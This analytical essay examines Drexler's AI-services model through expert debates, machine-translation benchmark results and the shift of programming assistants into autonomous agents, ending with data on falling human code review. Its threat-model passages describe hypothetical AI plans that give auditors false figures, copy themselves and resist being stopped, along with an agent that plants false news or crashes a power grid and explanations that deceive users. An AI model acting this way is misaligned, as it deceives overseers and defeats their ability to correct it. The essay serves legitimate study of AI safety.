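Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and decision theory, challenged the argument from bounded tasks in a 2019 exchange with Shah. Dai asked what would stop someone from connecting services into a general agent once the services were good enough. Shah replied that connecting bounded parts in a straightforward way would not produce anything that optimised over the long term. He gave the example of a plan-maker that thinks for an hour and writes a plan for some long task, and a plan-executor that reads the plan and carries out the next step. Each finishes its work quickly, so each is a service, and together they could take on almost any task. Shah maintained that the pair would have no instrumental goals.

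Dai asked Shah why, if the task were to cure cancer, a one-hour limit should prevent the plan-maker from producing a plan that caused human extinction and deceived anyone who might interfere. The limit restricts how long the system thinks, not how far ahead its plan reaches. Shah conceded the point.

Such a plan might have 400 steps spread over ten years. Step 12 rents more computing power than the trials need, in case prices rise. Step 30 stores a copy of the plan in a second data centre. Step 31 gives the hospital's auditors a false figure for the number of patients. The executor that performs step 31 runs for two minutes and has no goals for what happens afterward, and the plan-maker finished long ago. Anyone who tries to stop the project will still meet resistance, because the plan includes steps that make it harder to stop.

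Shah fell back on the view that the instrumental goals had moved "one level up", from the service to the plan. He felt that this made them easier to deal with, though he could not fully say why. One good reason is that people can read a plan and strike out steps before anyone acts on it. A rival service can look for flaws in it, and a model of human approval can flag steps that people would object to. The service that carries out the plan can work without permission to rent computers or copy files. If someone deletes the plan between two steps, no running system has a reason to prevent it. Shah contrasted this with an integrated agent, which has no separate plan to inspect and would not let people change its goal.

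Dai had already pointed out that someone in a hurry to build a powerful system might drop the requirement that people be able to follow the plans, and train the planner to write for the executor alone. He also argued that if the services were safe only because their designers had made them accept correction, their safety came much more from that property than from their being services. Shah agreed that splitting the work between planner and executor did not clearly solve any major problem, but still thought it markedly different from training one system as a whole to pursue one goal. Dai found it plausible that long-term strategic planning would be among the last services to arrive, but noted that Drexler had not made this argument.

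Dai made the stronger case on Shah's original claim, but Shah was right that separating planning from execution gives people more places to intervene. How much this helps depends on whether the plan stays readable and whether anyone has time to read it. Replanning makes the problem worse, because if the planner runs again with the same request whenever a step fails, the planner and executor together can pursue one aim for a decade even though no single run lasts more than an hour.

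### Ngo's dilemma and the orchestrator

An orchestrator manages a ten-year plan, and Ngo's dilemma in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* applies most strongly to orchestrators. Powerful services are hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into a competitive system.

Drexler has an answer for many services, because a service can be powerful in two ways. A theorem prover may solve problems that no mathematician can, yet run without a memory, a network connection or any control over its budget. Its power lies only in the quality of its solutions. An orchestrator needs a different kind of power, because it has to spend money, commission work, wait months for results and change course if they are poor. Training can make a translation system optimize only for the current sentence, but Ngo did not see how it could limit an orchestrator in the same way.

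Shah gave the reply Ngo had expected from Drexler, that the orchestrator could also be split into bounded services. Shah and Ngo agreed that their dispute came down to how well such work can be divided. The plan-maker and plan-executor are one attempt at dividing it, and they show that a system can have a long-range aim even when each of its parts is bounded.

Drexler wanted people to keep the long-range decisions. He accepted that competition in markets and on battlefields would push people to hand over tactical decisions, where a fast reaction can be decisive. But he argued that they have little incentive to give up control of strategy, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and they can evaluate advice before they follow it. Ngo expected that incentive to grow. He argued that once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's advice or another AI's execution of it, the company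 has no reason to keep employing them. The narrow systems would then merge into one that decides and acts, and its owners might well tell it to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

(In a later remark, Drexler doubted that even today's companies have such a goal. A firm can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live. An AI told to maximise the share price would inherit that gap between the number and the people it is supposed to benefit.)

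Shah was less worried. He compared the remaining human role to how he used a navigation app, nearly always following its directions but checking that it wasn't sending him down a closed road. Such a check takes little time, so a company that kept it would not fall far behind. Ngo replied that this would make the AI the chief executive and the humans its board of directors. Shah thought people have significant control over chief executives. Perhaps they do, but a flawed ten-year strategy is harder to spot than a closed road. The board may see nothing wrong until the eighth year, and in the meantime most of its information will come from the system it is supposed to oversee.

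### Soares's objection

In July 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an objection similar to Ngo's in a dialogue with an "Imaginary Eric", warning that he might be misrepresenting the real Eric Drexler. He argued that developers who split AI into separate services will either "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", in which case the services are irrelevant, or end up with so much general intelligence in one service that they face the whole problem of aligning it again.

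Soares bases this on a prediction he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point a system's abilities will start to carry over quickly to many new domains, but whatever kept its behaviour acceptable will not. A service that went through this change would be as dangerous as any other general agent. Soares also expected systems not divided into services to go through it first, and to end the world before people equipped with services could save it.

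Drexler replied that the objection confused the services model with his separate argument about collusion, and that neither assumes any limit on intelligence. In another exchange, he answered the charge of irrelevance more directly, writing that systems critics call weak could excel at engineering design, strategic planning and adversarial testing, provided the tasks had limits on time and resources. He would also resist the idea that intelligence has an essential core. He sees it as a property, like the capacity to predict or to solve problems, that many kinds of systems can have even if no one would call them minds.

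This deals with the possibility of irrelevance fairly well, because a service that designs a better vaccine in a week matters, whatever it lacks. Soares's other possibility is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what training will put inside a very intelligent component. The model permits such components, but that does not show that they would keep to their tasks. However, Soares offered his dialogues to show how he thinks and did not try to establish in them that the sharp left turn will happen, so they give someone who doubts it little reason to change their mind.

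A defender of services could also accept that one of them will be dangerously intelligent, and require its designs to be checked before anyone uses them. People would write a formal specification of the result they wanted, and a separate, simpler program would check every design against it. Nobody would have to trust the service's intentions. The alignment problem would be reduced to writing a specification with no disastrous gaps and building a checker that the service could not fool, which is still hard.

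### What moves and what remains

Drexler's proposal removes some of the dangers people usually fear from a general agent. A fixed version of a service cannot rewrite itself between testing and use. A system given a short task and a strict budget also has very little to gain from preserving itself. Both benefits are substantial and apply to much of what people use AI for.

Other dangers remain, but in different places. Systems still change over time, but they do so during development, where testers can examine each new version before its release. Long-range aims move into plans, orchestrators and the companies that own them. Opacity is confined to the inside of components, as long as developers keep the components separate. These shifts give people a better chance to notice trouble, but a developer under pressure can undo that by skipping the tests, dropping the readable plan or training the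 components together.

Drexler acknowledged dangers that his model does not address. In Chapter 14, he points out that criminals and hostile governments can use services too. He also describes products that harm people who are glad to have them, such as addictive games and messages tuned for appeal without regard to truth. Elsewhere he mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included making conversations as long as possible. Every conversation with it ends, so a limit on each task does not prevent whatever harm may build up over thousands of them.

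Another danger is that services come to act like an agent although nobody intended it. Evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler creatures, and Drexler took seriously the possibility that selection among AI systems could do something similar. People may also build an agent on purpose. Drexler imagined a system with access to the internet and other AI services, trained to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a share price will fall, then plant false news or crash a power grid to make it fall. Nearly every component of such a system might be an ordinary service, which shows why he saw no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents.

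Dai thought that Drexler's framing could itself do harm. If the main problem is what people choose to do with AI services, then developers can say that they only make a service and that someone else is responsible for its consequences. Dai also worried that services that increase risk might arrive before services that reduce it. Reducing risk, for example by predicting how a new technology will disrupt society, seems to require broad judgement, while many services that increase risk need only solve technical problems. Shah was hopeful that developers could add services to examine disruption, human blind spots and irreversible choices, but he had no detailed answer when Dai asked how they would build them.

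General agents remain possible under Drexler's proposal, and services make them easier to build. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later passage in which Drexler wrote that dangerous agents of superhuman ability might arrive fairly easily in the future his model describes, and that nobody may be able to prevent it. He hoped that by then people would have services strong enough to protect them. Dai could not see when people would have time to prepare, since anyone able to buy those services could use them to start building an agent the same day.

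## Machine translation: specialised services against general models

Drexler hoped that people would have strong services before anyone built a dangerous general agent, so his proposal depends on how well services perform. Translation is a natural first test because it was his own example of a superintelligent service that stays safe. It suited his argument because a system could know a great deal about the world and still do nothing but take in text and return a translation. A perfect translator would need some knowledge of every subject people write about. To put "The seal failed on the second flight" into German, for instance, a translator has to choose between *Dichtung*, a gasket, and *Siegel*, a seal on a document, which takes a little knowledge of aircraft.

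Machine translation is an easy case for Drexler on safety, because each translation is a bounded task that requires no long-term planning. The case on capability is less straightforward. Drexler expected narrow services to come from narrow systems, with training removing anything the task didn't need. We can compare that expectation with the results of a yearly translation contest that uses human judges.

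### What the judges preferred

The Conference on Machine Translation, still known as WMT from its years as a workshop, runs a contest for translation systems. Its older entrants were networks that developers trained only to translate, but by 2024 many were general language models. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human translations were still in the top group in 7 of 11 language pairs.

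A year later, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems on texts chosen to be difficult. In 16 language pairs, paid annotators marked the errors in the best systems' translations, and in 14 of those pairs they also gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. The table shows average scores for some translations from English. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 are general models. Shy-hunyuan-MT and Algharb are small models tuned for translation, with 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). ONLINE-B is a popular translation service whose name the organisers withheld.

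| Into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Algharb | ONLINE-B | Human translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 83.8 | 86.9 | 88.2 | 88.4 | not judged | 82.1 |
| Serbian | 94.2 | 90.0 | 92.2 | not judged | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 79.3 | 79.9 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 89.2 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 53.0 | 70.3 | 70.4 | 60.2 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 47.8 | 63.2 | not judged | 51.8 | 87.5 |
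| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 83.2 | 1.7 | 91.1 | 67.2 | 92.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 55.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 78.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first or tied for first among the machines in 14 of the 16 language pairs. Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 pairs that had them, though the languages and texts differed from those in 2024. Extra computation may explain part of Gemini's lead. The organisers left its reasoning mode on, so translating the main test set cost $250.80, about eight times as much as with the general model GPT-4.1. They could not tell how much the reasoning had helped.

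Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, concluded that dedicated engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below language models on every task. That is true of the best language models, but the dedicated engine ONLINE-B beat Claude 4 when translating into Serbian, Estonian and Icelandic, so general models were not always better. NLLB, an older model built only for translation, did much worse, scoring 24.1 into Icelandic.

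The specialised systems that did well were of a newer kind, built from general language models, as were most of the teams' entries. Algharb won outright in translation into Chinese and tied with Gemini in translation into Ukrainian, and Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best open model under 20 billion parameters in ten language pairs. The organisers list two entries as trained from scratch, and neither reached human evaluation.

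Comparing a general model with a tuned version of itself helps show what tuning adds. The contest included Command A, a general model from the company Cohere, and a version of it tuned for translation. Judges scored both in eight language pairs. The tuned version was clearly better in three (82.6 against 76.4 from English into Czech, for example), clearly worse in two, and about level in the other three. It lost by a wide margin into Egyptian Arabic, scoring 34.6 against the general model's 74.0. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic there instead of the dialect, and tuning may have strengthened that tendency. The tuned version also had the advantage of choosing among several drafts, so its gains did not all come from specialisation.

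### The specialists of 2026

For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to have human judges assess nearly every entry and to count a failure to follow instructions, such as a request for formal language, as a translation error. That rule puts systems that only translate at a disadvantage. Two developers have also published scores for their own translators on the 2026 texts, using language models as judges.

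Automatic scores can be misleading. In 2025, they put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human judges then ranked it considerably lower. The organisers suspected that its developers had trained it using the same kind of scores that were later used to rank it.

*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes Cohere's newer translator, which has the same foundation and size as the general model Command A+. On the 2026 texts it scored 83.6, against 76.5 for Command A+, 81.4 for DeepL and 68.2 for Google Translate. On an older set of texts, with a different scoring program, Command A+ was slightly ahead, by 81.0 to 80.6. Cohere had selected training examples using the same kind of judge that scored the 2026 texts, so part of the seven-point gain may come from fitting that judge's scoring rather than from better translation. The paper discloses that its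 lead author is also one of the WMT organisers. Tuning made a bigger difference on a test of using a customer's glossary, where the new model scored 89.7 and Command A+ 68.7. DeepL scored 47.8 on that test, while Gemma 4, a general model with 31 billion parameters, scored 92.1.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from Tencent's Hunyuan team, makes a stronger case for small specialists. The team's largest translator has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them at each step. It averaged 88.5 across four groups of tests, compared with 88.0 for the general model Qwen3.8-Max, when neither reasoned before answering. On the WMT texts alone, it scored 85.6 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 86.9.

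Reasoning raised the average score of the general model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 84.3 to 94.1, moving it from below Tencent's translator to well above it. However, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the two judges behind those scores, and under a third judge, from OpenAI, the gap between the two systems was less than one point. Human judges might not have settled the question either. Tencent compared ten professional annotators with a standard that experts had revised. When asked which of two translations was better, the annotators matched the standard 55% of the time on average and the automatic judge 60%, where chance would give roughly 50%.

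A difference of a point or two between strong systems therefore means little. We can be more confident that a small tuned model can translate about as well as a general model many times its size, for a fraction of the running cost. A large general model that reasons before translating is at least as good as the small one and probably better, so it suits work where quality matters more than cost. Older dedicated translation engines score below both in most tests, though DeepL remains competitive.

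### Training one system whole

Shah had predicted something like the rise of the general models. In correspondence with Drexler after his 2019 summary, he refined his objection, arguing that an opaque and well-integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of modules on any particular task, given enough data, computing power and model size. He meant only performance on the task itself, and agreed that the modular system would cope better with unfamiliar cases. Two years later he said that, at any given time, modular systems do the most complex tasks, because nobody can yet train one integrated system to do them. As resources grow, he said, integrated systems take over those tasks, and people find harder ones for the modular systems.

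Speech translation illustrates how a system can lose information when one module passes its output to another. In the 2025 contest, teams received recordings along with transcripts from a speech recogniser, and could work from the transcripts alone. Speech was the hardest material, probably because of errors in the transcripts. The best system into Estonian scored 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction. If the recogniser gets a name wrong, a translator working only from the transcript has to guess it from context, even though the recording still contains the right sounds. The comparison was not controlled, because the organisers chose the speech for its difficulty but did not choose the fiction that way.

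Drexler replied that the success of end-to-end training on single tasks does not carry over to a broad set of them. Developers can train one system end to end for celestial mechanics and another for ancient Greek, but the two skills have no common final result on which to train a single system. He expected few direct links between skills this distant and thought this came from the tasks themselves, while Shah suspected it came from the limits of human minds. One reader of their exchange proposed testing this by connecting the inner layers of a game-playing network to those of a Greek translator, training them together, and seeing whether the connections grow strong.

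Translation is an awkward case for Drexler's reply. Translating a paper on comets into Greek requires some knowledge of astronomy as well as Greek, and Drexler himself says that a translator can use knowledge of almost anything. That is probably a large part of why models trained on text of every kind overtook engines trained on little except translations. His claim better describes what happens inside the newer networks. Tencent's translator uses a tenth of its parameters at each step and Cohere's uses a little more than a tenth, so most of what the network contains is irrelevant to any one word. But the active parts can change at every step, and they need not correspond to subjects such as Greek or astronomy that a company could offer as separate services.

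### Paying once for general ability

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) gives a cost argument for why the new specialised translation models are built from general ones. In its example, each task costs $1 trillion to automate from scratch, but $1 billion once someone has spent $999 billion developing a general model.

On the same figures, automation could be sudden. Suppose that automating each of a thousand tasks would be worth $3 billion. Nobody would automate any of them from scratch, because each would cost more than 300 times what it returned. With a general model, each task brings in $2 billion more than its adaptation costs. Together they bring in $2 trillion, which easily covers the $999 billion invested in the model, so all thousand become worth automating at once.

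How sudden this would be depends on how quickly models become general. Barnett guessed that a model able to automate almost everything people do would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation as one barely general enough to automate a few valuable tasks. Even within translation, general models have become good at some languages before others. Claude 4 scored 90.0 into Serbian and 47.8 into Icelandic in the same contest. Adaptation can then fill gaps quickly. Tencent's previous translator covered 38 languages and averaged 63.9 on translation between Chinese and 64 languages outside that set. Its successor, which covers 102, averaged 91.5 on the same test.

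Barnett also argued that specialised models could survive because general models cost more to run. A company will want to shrink a model as far as each task allows. He thought a chief executive's job would benefit from all the generality available, while translation would need far less. Tencent's small translation model is close to what he described.

Another consequence is that seemingly independent services may come from the same family of base models. Seven of the 2025 entries started from Qwen models, six from EuroLLM and four from Gemma, so several competing translators may have inherited the same faults. Barnett expected that only a few companies could afford to train base models. He thought this might roughly make up for the shared faults, because a few developers are easier to control than many. Drexler's model allows for such concentration, but a reader of the 2019 report would hardly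 have expected it.

### Ten thousand small models for the price of one

Drexler made a cost argument in the other direction in *Orchestrating Intelligence*. The computation needed to train a model grows with its number of parameters *N* multiplied by the amount of text *D* it learns from. The best amount of text grows in proportion to *N*, so

training cost ∝ *N* × *D* ∝ *N*²

A model with 500 billion parameters is 10 times as large as one with 50 billion and 100 times as large as one with 5 billion. Training cost grows with the square of size, so training the largest model costs as much as training 100 models with 50 billion parameters or 10,000 with 5 billion. This arithmetic is correct. The 100 models would contain 5 trillion parameters in total and the 10,000 would contain 50 trillion, so Drexler credits them with 10 to 100 times the single model's capacity for information. Each small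 model is also 10 to 100 times cheaper to run.

But by the same formula, if every model needs text in proportion to its size, the 100 medium models need 10 times as much text in total as the large one, and the 10,000 small ones need 100 times as much. Developers then have to either find different text for each model, which is impossible in a field where people have written little, or train the models on much of the same text, so that they learn the same things many times over.

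Storing the same knowledge in every model can use up most of the fleet's extra capacity. Suppose that each medium model needs 45 of its 50 billion parameters for knowledge they all need, such as grammar, arithmetic and everyday facts. The fleet then has room for 45 billion parameters' worth of common knowledge and 100 × 5 = 500 billion of specialist knowledge. The total is 545 billion, only 9% more than the single model, and the small models could not hold the common knowledge. If the common knowledge took only 10 billion, the fleet would hold eight times as much as the single model. The advantage Drexler calculates therefore depends on how much knowledge every model needs, which his arithmetic leaves out.

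Another omission is transfer, where learning one task helps with another. Even the specialised translation models work across many languages. A set of 102 languages allows 102 × 101 = 10,302 directions of translation, about as many as there are models in Drexler's larger fleet, but Tencent did not train a model for each. Kocmi and colleagues explain that Cohere's developers randomly varied the target language in some training data to encourage transfer between languages.

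Somebody also has to choose the right specialist for each job, and a bad choice can lose far more than a good one gains. In the 2025 scores, Algharb beat Gemini by 4.6 points when translating into Chinese, while Shy-hunyuan-MT, an excellent translator in most pairs, trailed Gemini by 93.2 points when translating into Bhojpuri. With gains and losses of that size, one wrong choice in about 21 would cancel the benefit of using specialists. Checking which languages each model supports would prevent this mistake, but many differences between specialists are harder to spot from outside.

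Drexler acknowledged part of this. He attributed the limited results of specialisation so far to costs other than computation. Specialist models need people who know the field and can judge the training data, and someone must select the models and coordinate their work. He expected AI systems to take over much of that labour, and gave the example of Biomni, a research system in which one language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He also noted that developers can avoid some costs by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular task. The successful translators were made this way, but someone must first pay for the existing model, which makes the cost similar to the one Barnett described.

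His case is stronger for tasks further from language. In 2025 he estimated that the best speech recognition models had about 2 billion parameters or fewer, and the best robot control models about 0.1 billion.

### What "no free lunch" proves

In 2026, Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues argued for specialisation on more theoretical grounds and appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem. The mathematician David Wolpert proved a version of it for machine learning in 1996. Let *f* be a rule that assigns an answer to every possible input, and let a learner see some of the inputs with their answers. If *L*₁ and *L*₂ are any two learning methods, then

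Σ error(*L*₁, *f*) = Σ error(*L*₂, *f*)

where the sum runs over every possible rule *f*, and the error is the expected share of wrong answers on inputs the learner has not seen.

For example, suppose a program is given the first two entries in a list of three yes-or-no answers and has to predict the third. There are eight possible lists. For any first two answers, one list continues with yes and one with no, so every method of prediction is right on exactly four of the eight.

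The theorem gives little support for specialists over general models, because it weights all conceivable rules equally and nearly all of them are patternless. Real tasks have patterns, and different tasks often share them. A model that has learned how English marks the past tense can use this to translate news, summarise a contract and answer a question about history. The theorem doesn't rule out one model being the best at all three. Across all conceivable rules, a dedicated translator would also do no better than guessing. Specialists succeed because their developers know something about the task, and a general model may be able to learn the same thing.

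Limited capacity is a better argument for specialising. In a model of fixed size, parameters that store chemistry are not available for Czech, so a small model may translate better if it gives up chemistry. But theory alone cannot show how much better, and small models also have drawbacks. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings of a contest in shrinking models under the subtitle "No Free Lunch at Extreme Compression", and those of a contest in following instructions in many languages under "Small Models Are Not Yet Polyglots".

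### Bounded work from a general model

In the 2025 contest, the general models worked as services. The organisers' script sent a model one document with an instruction to translate it. If the model failed to return the whole translation, the script split the document into paragraphs. The script then stored the translation and the job ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro could also have written software or planned a holiday, but those abilities did not make the translation job open-ended. The same model can supply a translation service, a contract checker and a tutor, each with its own limits on input, time and spending.

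Drexler conceded in 2023 that he had not foreseen such models. They undermine his expectation that translation would be done by separately trained specialists, but translation remains a bounded task, as he described it, even when a general model does it.

Developers have to enforce the bounds of a general model differently from those of a dedicated engine, which can do little except translate. A general model may answer a question in the text instead of translating it, refuse the job or add something of its own, and the 2026 programme includes tests for refusals and invented additions. The software around the model has to catch these errors, and it also determines what the model receives and when it stops. Developers can even put agents inside these limits. Cohere's translator has an optional agentic mode, which raised its score on the WMT texts from 83.6 to 84.4 and also stops when the translation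 is ready.

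## Programming assistants: how tools became agents

The first programming assistants worked much like translation systems, which return a text and stop. They suggested lines of code that a developer could accept or ignore, but within three years their successors were editing files and running programs themselves. Writers on AI safety had argued since 2012 about whether AI would only give advice, and programming has been the fullest test of their predictions.

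### The debate over tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that very capable AI could be built as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. In his scheme, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the data. The tool then displays the action and its likely consequences, while the agent carries it out. Most software keeps the calculation separate from the action, so programmers can choose which kind to build. Karnofsky expected tools to be extraordinarily useful and far safer than agents, since they would have no motive to trick anyone.

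Tool AI is stricter than Drexler's proposal because a tool only gives people information, whereas a service may act if its task, budget and scope are limited.

Karnofsky had been criticising the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the idea was easy to describe in English but hard to turn into a program. Google Maps doesn't compare every possible route, and a program looking for a cancer treatment could not compare every possible action. It would need a model of the world, a way to search for plans, an understanding of what the user wants and a way to explain its answer. Any of these could go badly wrong, even in a program that only displays text. Explaining the answer is hard because a chess program's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions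 of positions. And if developers score the program on its user's outcome, a false explanation that steers the user well may score higher than a true one.

Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally takes the form of advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without first showing anyone a suggestion. He thought people stay involved mainly where programs can't yet do something that people can, which was a good guess about programming assistants.

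In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argued that for almost any goal, the best plan a tool AI could recommend may be to let the AI pursue the goal directly. A good plan makes full use of whatever the user controls, including the AI. The plan could also give the AI this role indirectly, by leading people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which would make it an agent in effect. A reader objected that a tool instructed to do a finite job and stop would stop. Armstrong replied that the plan it suggested before stopping could still turn it into an agent. He accepted that this was a toy case and that finding out how far it generalised would take much longer.

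Another reader asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool a little more like an agent each time it seemed a good idea. That concern is closer to what happened with programming assistants. The companies that built them and the developers who used them both wanted the change, so no assistant had to recommend it.

### Gwern's two claims

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, argues that agents are worth more than tools and also that they become more intelligent, two claims that need different answers.

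Gwern argues that agents are worth more because they act. People ask for directions because they want to get somewhere, so even good directions are a substitute for what they want. A person who has to approve each step also slows everything else down, just as unautomated work limits the pace of research. If a human overseer causes half the delay in a share-trading program, speeding up the rest can at most double the program's speed. The overseer may also contribute less as the AI improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

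The claim about intelligence is less obvious. Gwern argues that a system gets better answers if it can choose what to look at, how long to compute, which data to learn from and which experiments to run. Finding a fault in a program shows how much this can matter. Suppose version 0 works, version 1,000 doesn't, and a single change introduced the fault. A system that has to choose all its tests in advance must test all 999 versions in between to be sure of finding the change. A system that can choose each test after seeing the last result can start with version 500 and halve the range each time, so it needs only ten tests.

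Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must at least match the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, which Gwern acknowledges requires enough data. It also compares only results, so it ignores any damage an agent does on the way to a correct answer.

Drexler can answer the claim about intelligence better than Karnofsky could. Some of the choices on Gwern's list happen inside a network, such as giving more weight to certain parts of the input, and modern translation systems make those choices even though they only translate. Others, such as selecting training data or designing networks, belong to AI research, which Drexler treats as a set of services that make other services. Even the search for the faulty change is a bounded task that starts with a thousand versions and ends with one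 version number. The system must be free to choose its next test, but it doesn't need a goal that outlasts the search. Gwern's argument would support a general agent only if one system gained much from making all these choices together, and the examples in the essay don't establish that.

The economic claim is harder for Drexler because it concerns the people who review results between services. If someone has to approve each result before the next service starts, ten services will be slower than one agent that continues without approval. An orchestrator can pass the results along instead, but then the collection also acts without waiting for anyone. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, lists when people would want agents as one of the questions he says little about.

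### From suggesting code to delivering it

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives a short history of AI products for programmers. The table adds chat, which the paper mentions but leaves out of its analysis.

| Product | Arrived | What the system does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | June 2022 | Suggests the next few lines | Accepts or rejects each suggestion |
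| Chat | November 2022 | Explains code, finds errors and writes short passages | Copies the code across and runs it |
| Supervised agent | Early 2025 | Finds the relevant files, edits them, runs tests and tries again | Watches and approves |
| Delegated agent | May 2025 | Takes a written task, works alone on a remote machine and submits a finished change | Reviews the result |

Completion and chat are tools in Karnofsky's sense, while both kinds of agent act themselves. The tools were already useful. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials covering 4,867 developers and found that those with code completion finished 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

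Agents save time because they don't have to wait for a person between rounds of work. Suppose fixing a fault takes twelve rounds of editing and testing. The model needs two minutes a round, and a developer using chat needs another five to paste in the code, run it and copy back the error message. With chat, the job takes 12 × (2 + 5) = 84 minutes. An agent that runs the tests itself takes 12 × 2 = 24 minutes, and the developer can do something else during that time.

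Programming also suits agents because computers can check much of it. A test passes or fails within seconds, so an agent can correct its own mistakes, and its developers can train it by rewarding the attempts that pass. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review article, credits this kind of training with much of the progress in coding and mathematics.

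METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures that progress in hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. The agent itself may need much less time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, both for success about half the time. The second figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks that long.

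In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 had been tasks of 24 hours.

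The trend is more certain than any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated horizon of 40 hours could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

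Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released ten weeks earlier, but only on tasks with checkable results. Agents have therefore advanced fastest on work that Drexler would also find easy to package as a service, because a client can state the job in advance and verify the result.

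### More code, fewer readers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of doubling the number of pull requests they merged with the help of AI within twelve months.

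Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 2.09 times. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, with other developers in the same month as a control. Their preferred model was

log(*y*) = *α* + *γ* + *β*₁ × adopted + *β*₂ × log(1 + *c*)

Here *y* is one developer's pull requests in one month, *α* is that developer's usual level, and *γ* is whatever affected everyone that month. "Adopted" is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 otherwise, and *c* counts the lines AI had written for the developer up to the month before. Starting to use AI added 0.11 to the logarithm, a gain of about 12%. By April 2026 accumulated use had added another 0.27. The total of 0.38 means AI raised a developer's output by about 46%, since e^0.38 is 1.46.

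The true effect on the company lies between 1.46 and 2.09 times, since some of the shared increase may have come from AI. Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the heaviest users, who roughly tripled their output, may have been unusually productive anyway. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate gains that build up over time. The company was also close to an ideal case, with no limit on spending and many new projects. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was only 12% and could have been due to chance. An earlier trial that He and colleagues cite found that experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI.

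The company handled the extra output partly by reading a smaller share of it. Total pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

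Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But that share doesn't reflect faults that take months to appear, or whether anyone still understands the code.

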